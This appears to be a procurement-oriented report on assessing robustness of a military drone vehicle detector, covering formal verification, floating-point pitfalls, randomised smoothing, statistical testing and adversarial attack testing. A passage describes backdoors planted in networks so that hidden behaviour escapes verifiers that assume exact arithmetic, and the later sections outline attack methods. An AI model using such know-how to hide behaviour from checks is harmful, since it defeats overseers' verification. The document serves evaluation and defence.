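The same experiment shows how much accuracy buyers may have to give up for provable robustness. One classifier was right on 84% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which show everyday objects in ten classes. It was provably right on 66% when each pixel could change by two brightness steps. A similar network trained to withstand eight steps, which is still a much smaller change than thick fog causes, was right on only 57% of unchanged images and provably right on 35%.

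### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are software and can contain bugs. The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the number of wrong answers depended on how they checked counterexamples. When a counterexample had to break the property exactly, they counted 62 wrong or unsupported answers across three tools. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the claimed proofs, and the total rose to 495 across five tools. α,β-CROWN gave no such answers under either rule.

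The strict count was too lenient, as one benchmark shows. Its designers had hidden a counterexample in each of its 50 questions, so any reported proof had to be wrong. The strict rule penalised none of the 12 proofs reported by NeuralSAT, the runner-up, or the 18 reported by another tool, CORA.

Most of the 437 errors attributed to SobolBox under the looser rule arose because the tool is designed to report a property as proved if its search finds no violation. It samples inputs and searches for the most dangerous ones. Its developer calls results reached this way "high-confidence but unsound". A buyer who saw only the word "verified" in a supplier's report would not know that the tool had searched for violations rather than proved that none exist.

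In 2026 the organisers tightened the rule on inputs and added a middle category for borderline counterexamples, which earn a tool full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one and Agate gave 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

A perfect score can be a sign that a verification tool is unsound, meaning that it can report proofs of false claims. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in a transformer benchmark, while the overall winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools, because they removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples. ACT may have found a better method, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

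The obvious safeguard is to run two verifiers built by different teams. This is getting easier. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, had no wrong answers, and its two developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A stronger safeguard would be for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program could check. The competition organisers describe this as a long-term goal, so a buyer can't yet assume that a tool will do it.

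### Collision avoidance and other aviation uses

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. Researchers wrote ten properties that the advice should satisfy and turned them into 186 verification problems. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

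The counterexamples are as valuable as the proofs because they show engineers the exact situation in which the advice breaks the rule. The case also suits formal verification unusually well. The network has only five inputs, each a physical quantity, so an engineer can write a property that covers a whole range of encounters rather than small changes to one recorded encounter.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The networks take sensor readings as input, and the properties to verify include that the estimate stays stable when some readings shift by 5% to 40%. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 questions, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. A second Collins benchmark, much closer in scale to an image detector, had 1.2 million input values. In 2025, two tools solved its six questions,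 finding a counterexample for each.

These results suggest that a defence buyer should ask for proof about small networks first. Another benchmark tests the stability of a flight controller for a simplified quadrotor drone, with six inputs and 275 parameters. In 2026 the two leading tools settled all 80 questions, proving that the property held in 68. The ministry might get useful proofs about a small controller on its drone even if it cannot get them for the vehicle detector. For larger networks, suppliers are more likely to offer statistical certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing.

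### Proofs about exact arithmetic can fail on real computers

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer loses the 1 when it rounds the first sum. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1.

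Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to find inputs that disproved the results of two verifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested whether a proof would carry over to deployed hardware. They planted backdoors in networks and used the computing environment as the trigger, so the hidden behaviour could depend on the order of a sum or the number of digits stored. For example, a network could behave normally when the sum above gives 1 and misbehave when it gives 0, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would only compute the 1.

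At the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

Murray measured how much this matters in practice by testing a certifier, a program that issues robustness guarantees, whose code Murray and two colleagues had earlier proved correct. The certifier runs a quick check that multiplies the most the margin can change per unit of input change by the allowed change, then compares the result with the margin at the starting image. In the small network above, the margin can change by at most four times the largest input change. It starts at 0.5 and can lose no more than 0.4, so it stays positive.

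For normally trained networks using 32-bit numbers, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. At the usual test distances, a search of the certified images found none. Murray then modified a network that reads handwritten digits, adding a million to every unit in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. The two steps almost completely cancel with exact numbers but leave large rounding errors with 32-bit numbers. The modified network was still right on 98.33% of test images, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray found successful attacks on 24 of those. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network made 370 guarantees, or 7.9%, false.

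A proof that assumes exact arithmetic is reasonable evidence for an honestly built 32-bit network. It is weak evidence if someone may have tampered with the parameters, because the certifier could not tell the tampered network from the honest one.

Several groups have proposed solutions. Murray's new certifier adds an allowance for the worst rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set, and it rejected every guarantee that the earlier tests had disproved. On most networks, the allowance only slightly reduces the share of images that are both correctly classified and guaranteed. That share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on handwritten digits, but from 36% to 17% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 28%. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) instead verify the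 program code that runs the network. The largest network in their benchmark has only 170,000 parameters, and Murray notes that existing tools solve few of the benchmark's questions. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot use constraint solving to address the same problem.

None of this yet covers the ministry's drone. Murray's certifier handles only simple, fully connected ReLU networks, while image detectors generally use other kinds of layer. The certifier also assumes standard rounding, which specialised chips may not follow. Neither it nor the main rival tool could guarantee a single image with 16-bit numbers, which small onboard computers often use to save memory and power. The ministry should ask which number format and hardware a proof assumes, and what a supplier means by "floating-point sound", which can refer to rounding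 inside the verifier, the network, or both.

### Fog, camouflage and new vehicles are hard to specify

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the part of the international series that covers mathematical proof. The assessor defines the range of inputs, chooses a property to check and picks a technique suited to the network. The properties include stability (whether the decision stays the same across the range) and sensitivity (how far the output can move). Others concern which inputs influence the decision and whether a controller can reach an unsafe state. The standard also covers how to apply these checks as a system moves from design into operation.

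A supplier can follow the standard carefully and still prove something of little use, because the standard doesn't supply the range of inputs the proof must cover. Engineers can write that range for collision avoidance as limits on five physical quantities, but for images they have to describe in numbers every picture that "fog" or "camouflage" might produce. The specification gap is the difference between the input changes a buyer cares about and those anyone can describe in numbers.

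A limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor description of fog. Suppose fog brightens a dark pixel by 70 steps. Letting every pixel vary independently by 70 steps would include the foggy image, but it would also include random speckle that completely hides the vehicle. No useful detector could pass, so failing to find a proof would not show whether the detector works in fog.

A better approach is to apply a formula for fog to the network's input images. A simple formula mixes each pixel of a clear image with a uniform grey, in an amount set by a single number. The verifier can then check every value of that number between, say, 0% and 40% grey. The resulting set of images is much smaller and more realistic, but real fog is patchy and gets thicker with distance. The proof would cover only the fog that the formula produces, so somebody would still have to compare the formula with photographs.

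Researchers have also used generative models, networks that produce images, to define the changes. In one competition benchmark, a generative model slants handwritten digits, and a classifier must correctly identify every version within a set range. The best tools settled all 72 questions in 2026, proving that the classifier met this requirement in 64. The approach could in principle extend to weather, but the proof can cover only images the generator can produce. It would not cover fog lying in a valley, for example, if the generator had never learned to produce it.

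Even simple physical changes can be difficult to verify. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers slight camera movements. It allows each pixel to take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement, so the possible inputs include images that no camera position would produce. To keep verification manageable, it limits the movements to distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a drone in wind moves between frames. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, some of which may be images that could never occur.

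Camouflage is harder still, because paint and netting can change almost every visible part of a vehicle. A set of all possible paint schemes would include some that make a lorry look exactly like a bush, and no detector could be correct on all of them. New types of vehicle pose a more basic problem, because there is no labelled image to start from. Proofs about small changes to pictures of known lorries provide no evidence about a missile launcher that the developer has never seen.

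### Trying to prove clause (c)

Clause (c) is easier to write as a perturbation set than fog is, because the opponent's printed patterns cover at most 5% of a vehicle's visible surface.

Suppose a vehicle takes up 60 by 30 pixels in a drone image. An opponent who can alter five per cent of those pixels controls 90 of them, each with three colour values, or 270 numbers in total. A cautious verifier would let each number take any possible value. If the altered pixels form a single rectangle of 9 by 10 pixels in a fixed orientation, it can go in 1,092 positions. Checking every position on 200 withheld images would take 218,400 proof attempts. At 100 seconds each, that is about 253 days on one computer, or two and a half days on a hundred.

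But clause (c) doesn't limit the opponent to a single rectangle. There are more than 10^150 ways to choose 90 separate pixels out of 1,800, so checking them one at a time is impossible, and a verifier that covered them together would probably produce bounds too loose to prove anything. The measurement is also ambiguous, because 5% of the visible surface can be more or less than 5% of the pixels. A panel facing the camera takes up more of the image than a panel of the same size seen at an angle.

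If the ministry settles on a single rectangle, it still has to combine the results for individual images into a detection rate. If the verifier proves the property for 120 of the 200 images, finds counterexamples for 50 and runs out of time on 30, the detector withstands every such pattern on between 60% and 75% of the images. The clause's 70% threshold falls inside that range, so the ministry cannot yet tell whether the detector meets it, although attack tests can narrow the range.

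The 50 counterexamples don't mean that the detector would miss those 50 vehicles in the field. The verifier used the model's parameters to find them, while clause (c) assumes an opponent who has no access to the model. Some may also need colours that a printer can't produce. A proof, however, holds whatever the opponent knows. If the verifier had proved 140 images, the detector would have met the 70% figure on this set even against someone who had stolen the model. Sampling error would still apply to vehicles outside the set, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 64%.

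All this assumes that the ministry's assessors have the network file, including its parameters, and tools that can process it. The nearest equivalent in the competition is the object detector in the table. Its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one and used images only 52 pixels square. They also checked the network's raw output, but a delivered system may shrink images before detection and merge overlapping boxes afterwards. Either step could change which vehicles the operator sees.

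The ministry could make proof more practical by adding a narrower version of clause (c) that covers one rectangular pattern of a stated size in pixels, with a separate detection rate. It would need to keep the original clause and test it by other means, since an opponent could use two stickers.

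## Statistical guarantees from random sampling

When a network is too large for an exact verifier, a supplier can test it on random inputs and calculate a statistical guarantee from the results. Sampling can support two very different guarantees, and a supplier could describe either as "statistically certified".

A certified radius covers a single image, even against an opponent who chooses the change to the image, although a radius found by sampling holds only at a stated confidence. A limit on the failure rate covers a population of images. For example, it might guarantee that the model fails on no more than 1% of the images it will meet in its operating conditions. Neither guarantee implies the other. A detector could give steady outputs under small changes to every image and still miss half the vehicles in fog. Another could find 99% of vehicles in all weathers but miss any of them when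 an opponent alters a few hundred pixels.

### How randomised smoothing certifies one image

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that most later work uses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
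2. Run the model on each copy and count how often it gives each label. A small first batch identifies the leading label, and a larger fresh batch supplies the count.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the model gives the leading label to a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). If not, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the average. It is 0 when p is 50% and about 2 when p is 97.7%. The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

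The formula works because an opponent who shifts the image also shifts all its noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new sets of copies overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a model whose boundary between labels is a flat surface perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For that model, a shift of size d cuts the leading label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. The share reaches one half when d equals σΦ⁻¹(p). No model can do worse, so the formula holds for a network of any size or design. For a vehicle detector, the label can be whether it reports a vehicle at a given spot.

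Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, p is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993. Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2, so the radius is about 1.6, the largest this test can give. With 100,000 copies the maximum rises only to 1.9, and with 200 it drops to 0.9. If only 9,900 of the 10,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 1.1.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 pixel values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.6 allows a change of about one grey level in 255 per value when the change is spread evenly over all of them. An opponent can also concentrate the change on fewer values. The rectangular pattern in the ministry's clause (c) covered 90 pixels, or 270 values, and a radius of 1.6 allows each of those to change by about 25 levels. A black-and-white print on grey paint could change them by more than 100, so the certificate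 doesn't cover the attack that clause (c) describes.

The 99.9% applies to each image separately. In a batch of 1,000 certificates, up to one would be false on average.

### What current methods can certify

The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The score requires a correct label because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that confidently mistakes a lorry for a barn can have a large certified radius for "barn".

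The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2025 figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), whose method cleans up each noisy copy with an image-generating network before classifying it. The 2026 figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026).

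| Method | Correct on unchanged images | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% or 57%, depending on σ | 49% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 74% | 64% |
| Standard smoothing, rerun by Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| UCAN, a rival method, run by Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
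| Lin and colleagues' own method, 2026 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

Results have improved since 2019, but the best figure, Hedayatnia and colleagues' 74%, comes from only 100 ImageNet images. Given sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Small test sets are common because certification is slow. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, used 250 images.

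Lin and colleagues cut the time per image from over 120 seconds to about 11, but their guarantee is weaker. Their method runs the network once and estimates how noise would spread through it, treating the network as linear near the image. It then draws random samples from that estimate. The confidence calculation accounts for sampling error, but not for error in the estimate itself. A buyer should treat the 58.2% as an approximation and ask for ordinary smoothing on some of the same images as a check.

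Standard smoothing works only if the model can cope with noise. When Lin and colleagues applied it to a model that had never seen noisy images in training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 45.4% to 0.2%. A supplier can avoid retraining an existing model by cleaning up the noisy copies before the model classifies them. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 62% at radius 0.5 for a classifier used this way without retraining, compared with 74% for the one they retrained to suit the clean-up network.

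The certificate covers only the vote, so the ministry would have to field the vote rather than the original model. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image on a graphics card, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 noisy copies. That could suit a ground station analysing still images, but a small computer on a drone would struggle to keep up with video. With 100 copies, the classifier also abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. In the field, an abstention may mean a missed vehicle, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an opponent could cause abstentions on purpose with changes smaller than the certified radius.

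A low certified figure does not prove that a model is weak. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy up to 30 percentage points below the robustness measured under attack. The paper attributes this gap to a conservative confidence bound based on 200 samples. Part of the gap may instead come from weak attacks, because the researchers built them against a different model and then transferred them.

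Suppliers may also offer certificates that involve no sampling. Like the certifier Murray tested, these rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters.

### How many trials show that failures are rare

To limit a failure rate, testers draw cases at random from the operating conditions and count the failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a rate of f or worse at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

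n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

This gives 29 failure-free trials for a failure rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the rate.

Clause (a) requires the detector to find 90% of vehicles at 95% confidence. The detector would meet this requirement in a test of 29 vehicles with no misses, 46 with one miss, or 61 with two. In a test of 1,000 vehicles, it would have to find at least 916.

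The ministry must fix the number of trials beforehand and count every run. A detector that finds exactly 90% of vehicles has about a 5% chance of finding all 29 vehicles in a test. If the supplier runs the test 20 times with fresh vehicles and reports only the best run, the chance that it reports a perfect score rises to about 62%.

A small sample can also be unfair to the supplier. Suppose the ministry adds the missing 95% confidence level to clause (b), names six conditions and tests 100 vehicles in each. To demonstrate an 80% detection rate, the detector has to find at least 87 of the 100 vehicles in each condition. A detector with a true detection rate of 90% in every condition would pass any one test about 88% of the time, but would pass all six only about 45% of the time. With 300 vehicles per condition, the pass mark falls from 87% to 84% (252 vehicles), and the same detector would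 pass all six tests more than 99% of the time.

The requirement sets no limit on false alarms. Such a limit would need its own test, measured in hours of flight. To show a rate below one false alarm per 100 hours, the ministry needs about 300 hours of representative footage with no false alarms.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

By the same arithmetic, testing takes far too long for systems that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, makes the classic argument. If a flight-control system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

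Butler and Finelli then ruled out the usual ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this with published data on six programs and found that, even if the trend held, exposing the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions would almost never fail together. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Checking that such shared failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

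The argument treats software as a black box, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a handwritten program. It has limits, because a system that receives one input a month, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 16 days of testing. More importantly for the ministry, a requirement to find 90% of vehicles is far below the level of reliability the argument concerns. The argument matters if the detector's output feeds a function that must almost never fail, such as deciding without a human check that an area is clear of people.

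Bayesian statisticians reply that testers usually have some evidence before a test begins, such as design reviews, proofs about components and the record of similar systems. They use this evidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then update those probabilities with the test results. Suppose a component fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in 10,000, and earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure of the lower rate. A run of 830 trials without a failure raises that to 95%. If they had been only 50% sure, they would have needed 3,270 trials without a failure to reach 95%.

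This reduces the testing needed if the earlier evidence is sound, but it isn't enough to support claims of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours rather than once in ten million. After 10,000 hours (more than a year) of testing without a failure, they should be 90.01% sure. Nearly all their confidence comes from before the test, so a sceptical buyer can reasonably ask what it was based on.

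Specialists in software reliability therefore tend to make moderate claims. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that have scientific support as "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Dstl, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all. Where it is possible, a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

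Prior evidence is harder to reuse for machine learning systems because retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input. A clean record for last year's detector is therefore only weak evidence about this year's. The ministry could give the old record some weight, but it should agree on that weight with the supplier before the test, because either side will be tempted to adjust it afterwards.

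### Why 1,000 images may count as 208

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, which drone footage rarely provides. Twenty vehicles filmed on one flight share the same light, height, camera and background, so if the detector misses one, it is more likely to miss the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of vehicles in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 1,000 vehicles in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the sample is about as informative as 1,000 / 4.8 ≈ 208 independent vehicles. With a correlation of 1, it would be only as informative as 50 independent vehicles, one for each flight.

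The correction could change the ministry's decision. A detector that finds 920 of 1,000 independent vehicles meets clause (a), because the pass mark is 916. With an effective sample of 208, the pass mark rises to about 94%, so the same 92% score fails.

More footage from the same flights barely helps. Doubling each group to 40 vehicles gives 2,000 vehicles but raises the effective sample size only from 208 to 227. Doubling the number of flights instead would raise it to 417. The ministry should therefore specify a minimum number of separate flights, places and days as well as a number of vehicles. It also has to estimate the correlation, preferably from a pilot test, because a supplier who assumes it is zero will overstate the confidence the results support.

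### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO/IEC 24029-3, the third part of the international series on neural-network robustness, covers statistical methods but is not yet a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated the full draft in December 2025 with a warning that it could change without notice. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO's schedule, and ISO's catalogue still lists it as under development. A contract that cites it should give the date of the draft, or the parties may be bound by different texts.

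The draft offers several ways to measure robustness. Testers can measure how much performance drops between normal and altered conditions, or change inputs in a defined way and count how many outputs go wrong. They can also estimate the probability of a failure near a given input, using simulation methods designed to find rare events. Whichever method they use, the organisation must define the intended operating conditions, justify its thresholds and test each part of the range against its own threshold. It must also test meaningful combinations of changes, such as fog with a dirty lens, as well as each change alone.

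These rules are useful and support the ministry's decision to write clause (b) condition by condition. But the draft sets no sample size or confidence level. It compares the measured result directly with the threshold, so a detector could pass on 40 foggy images by luck. It also has no correction for correlated images. The ministry would have to add all three to the contract.

Two other rules in the draft could let a poor system pass. If nobody has set a threshold at the start of a project, the organisation can set one during development, based on the model's baseline performance. A supplier could then choose a threshold it already knows it can meet. The draft also treats a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold, so a detector that finds 40% of vehicles in clear weather and 38% in fog could pass even though it misses most vehicles in both conditions.

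The draft acknowledges that its methods for estimating failure probability are "not sound", meaning that a good result is not a proof. It also says they "can explore the entire input space", which is true only in that a random sample can come from anywhere in that space. Any sample includes only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

### Opponents and unsampled places

A failure rate estimated by random sampling is an average over randomly chosen inputs, but an opponent chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose the ministry prints 2,995 random patterns within the limits of clause (c) and the detector finds the vehicle every time. At 95% confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 such patterns would hide the vehicle, but one in 10,000 still might. An opponent with a similar detector can try far more than 10,000 patterns on a computer and print only the best. If that pattern also works on the ministry's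 detector, the failure rate against this opponent could be close to 100%, even though the ministry's calculation would still be correct for random patterns. Brau and colleagues note that harmful changes of this kind take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

A certified radius holds against an opponent, but only for changes within that radius and only on the certified images. Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so if a smoothed detector has a certified accuracy of 74%, an opponent can concentrate on situations like those in the other 26%, for example by parking under trees.

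A similar problem arises without any opponent when the test sample does not represent the places where the system is used. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles on open ground and 70% in forest. A test with four open-ground vehicles for every forest one gives an overall rate of 90%. If the ministry sends the drones to a region where the proportions are reversed, the rate falls to 75%, although the detector has not changed. Because the testers measured both kinds of terrain, the ministry can predict the new rate by reweighting the results. It cannot predict the rate for a city this way if the sample contained no city streets, however many vehicles the detector found elsewhere.

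## Testing by deliberate attack

In attack testing, an evaluator acts as an opponent and searches for inputs that make the system fail, within the limits of the threat model. This works on large networks and real objects that no verifier can handle. However, the search can miss failures, so the result depends on the attacker's skill as well as the system's quality.

### Four ways to search for a failure

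**Gradient-based search** needs white-box access. The gradient shows how the model's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The tester moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. In symbols, the tester looks for the change δ, within the perturbation set Δ, that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ in Δ

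Here f is the model, x the image, y the correct answer and L a measure of how wrong the output is.

The two-input network from the discussion of proof shows how such a search can miss a failure. Its margin was ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, and both inputs started at 0.5. Suppose each input may now move by up to 0.15, slightly more than the network can withstand. At the starting point the second unit outputs zero, so the search follows the gradient by lowering both inputs. It ends at (0.35, 0.35) with a margin of 0.2 and reports no failure. But at (0.65, 0.35) the margin is −0.1 and the network is wrong. A search from a random point finds this failure about half the time, when x1 starts above x2. A test with ten random starts would miss it about once in a thousand times.

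**Query-based search** needs only black-box access. The tester submits altered images, sees how the output changes and keeps the alterations that help the attack. This takes many more runs of the model than an attack that uses its parameters. The rectangular pattern considered for clause (c) had 270 colour values, so estimating the gradient by altering one value at a time takes about 270 queries per step. A tester with the parameters can get the same information from a single backward pass through the network.

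**Transfer** needs no access to the target. The tester builds the attack against a substitute model and then tries it on the real one, which often shares the same weaknesses. This is the only search available to the opponent in clause (c), who can neither see nor query the detector. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, used this method to test detectors that find cars in aerial images, giving the attacker a public model and the defender's training images. If an attack built on one substitute fails, the ministry should try several others before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

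Physical attacks put a pattern on an object to make the system err. The tester searches for one pattern that works across many simulated sizes, angles and light levels, in colours that a printer can reproduce, then prints it and films the result.

### What a success proves, and what a failure leaves open

One successful attack refutes a claim that no allowed change can alter the output. Clause (c) allows the detector to miss up to 30% of vehicles, so refuting it takes enough successful attacks to push detection below 70%. The attacks also have to fall within the threat model, which for clause (c) excludes patterns designed using the detector's parameters.

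A failed attack shows only that one search, with one budget, found nothing. To establish robustness, the ministry needs proof as well.

Suppose testers run a verifier and a set of attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same perturbation set. The verifier proves that the model is robust on 620 images. The attacks find errors on 250, including any images that the model gets wrong without interference. The other 130 are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the model is right and stays right under every change in the perturbation set. It is at least 620 / 1,000 = 62%, and at most (1,000 − 250) / 1,000 = 75%.

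If the threshold is 70%, the ministry can't yet decide. It needs 80 more proofs to show that the model passes on these images, or 51 more broken images to show that it fails. Better proof methods can only raise the lower bound of 62%, and better attacks can only reduce the upper bound of 75%. A supplier who reports "75% robust accuracy under attack" has therefore given only the upper bound. For a full-sized object detector that no verifier can handle, the lower bound is zero.

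Allowing for sampling error, the robust accuracy on similar images could plausibly lie anywhere from 59% to 78%.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

A supplier might add a step that rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the detector. Tiny changes to the image then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient search stops at once. But the detector may be almost as easy to fool as before, with slightly larger changes. Researchers call this gradient masking. A tester who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, then check the resulting images on the real system.

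Developers have often missed this in their own tests. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the papers on thirteen published defences, looked for reasons why each might still fail, and built an attack to suit. They got past the defences even though the original evaluations had looked reassuring. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews similar cases. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks, and robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues broke defences that clean up an image with a generative model. Earlier tests had calculated the gradients incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. (The certificates from randomised smoothing do not depend on attack results, so this finding doesn't undermine them.)

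Wang and colleagues addressed this concern by running a "defence-aware" attack as well as the transfer attack. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker has the trained parameters and knows how the defence works. The transfer attack is closer to what an opponent would probably do, while the defence-aware attack shows what could happen if those details leaked. The ministry should ask for both results. The contract should also require the supplier to disclose every defensive step, because testers who don't know about a step such as a rounding function may waste their time attacking it.

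The rest of the system also affects whether an attack works. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides the sign in a few frames may therefore have no effect on the system, even though it counts as a success against the model. The study estimated that success rates against the model alone and against the whole system could differ by about 50 percentage points. If the ministry's drone tracks vehicles between frames, testers should count the vehicles that the operator loses track of, rather than the frames in which the model fails to draw a box.

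### Attack tools that miss failures

Few buyers write their own attacks. Most use software libraries, which vary a lot in quality. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' creators. It tested them on nine image classifiers, some of them defended, and allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient search.

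The main measure was how small a change each attack needed. For each image, the researchers used the smallest harmful change that any attack found as the benchmark. An implementation that matched this benchmark on every image would score 100%.

One leading attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. The ART version still fooled the models on almost 99% of images when it could make changes of any size, but it made much larger changes than necessary because, by default, ART restarted the search five times instead of once. This used up the search's allowance before it could try smaller changes. Restarts are useful, as the two-input network showed, but only if the allowance grows with them.

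The original code for an attack isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, under two other measures of the size of a change to an image, the original version of APGD scored 36% and 39%, while another library's version scored 96% and 97%. That library used a different default measure of how wrong an output is. The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. No attack scored 100%, so combining several gives a better test than using only the best one.

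A certificate based on a weak attack tool overstates robustness. In the example of 1,000 images, suppose the supplier's tool breaks only 100 of the 250 images that a good set of attacks would break. The supplier then reports robust accuracy of 90% instead of 75%, and the detector appears to meet an 80% threshold that it actually misses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that weak attacks could lead assessors to certify models that are still easy to fool. The ministry therefore needs the certificate to give the attack's library, version and settings as well as its name.

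An easy way to check an attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. An attack that can replace the whole image should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. In the AttackBench tests, one library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images without a limit.

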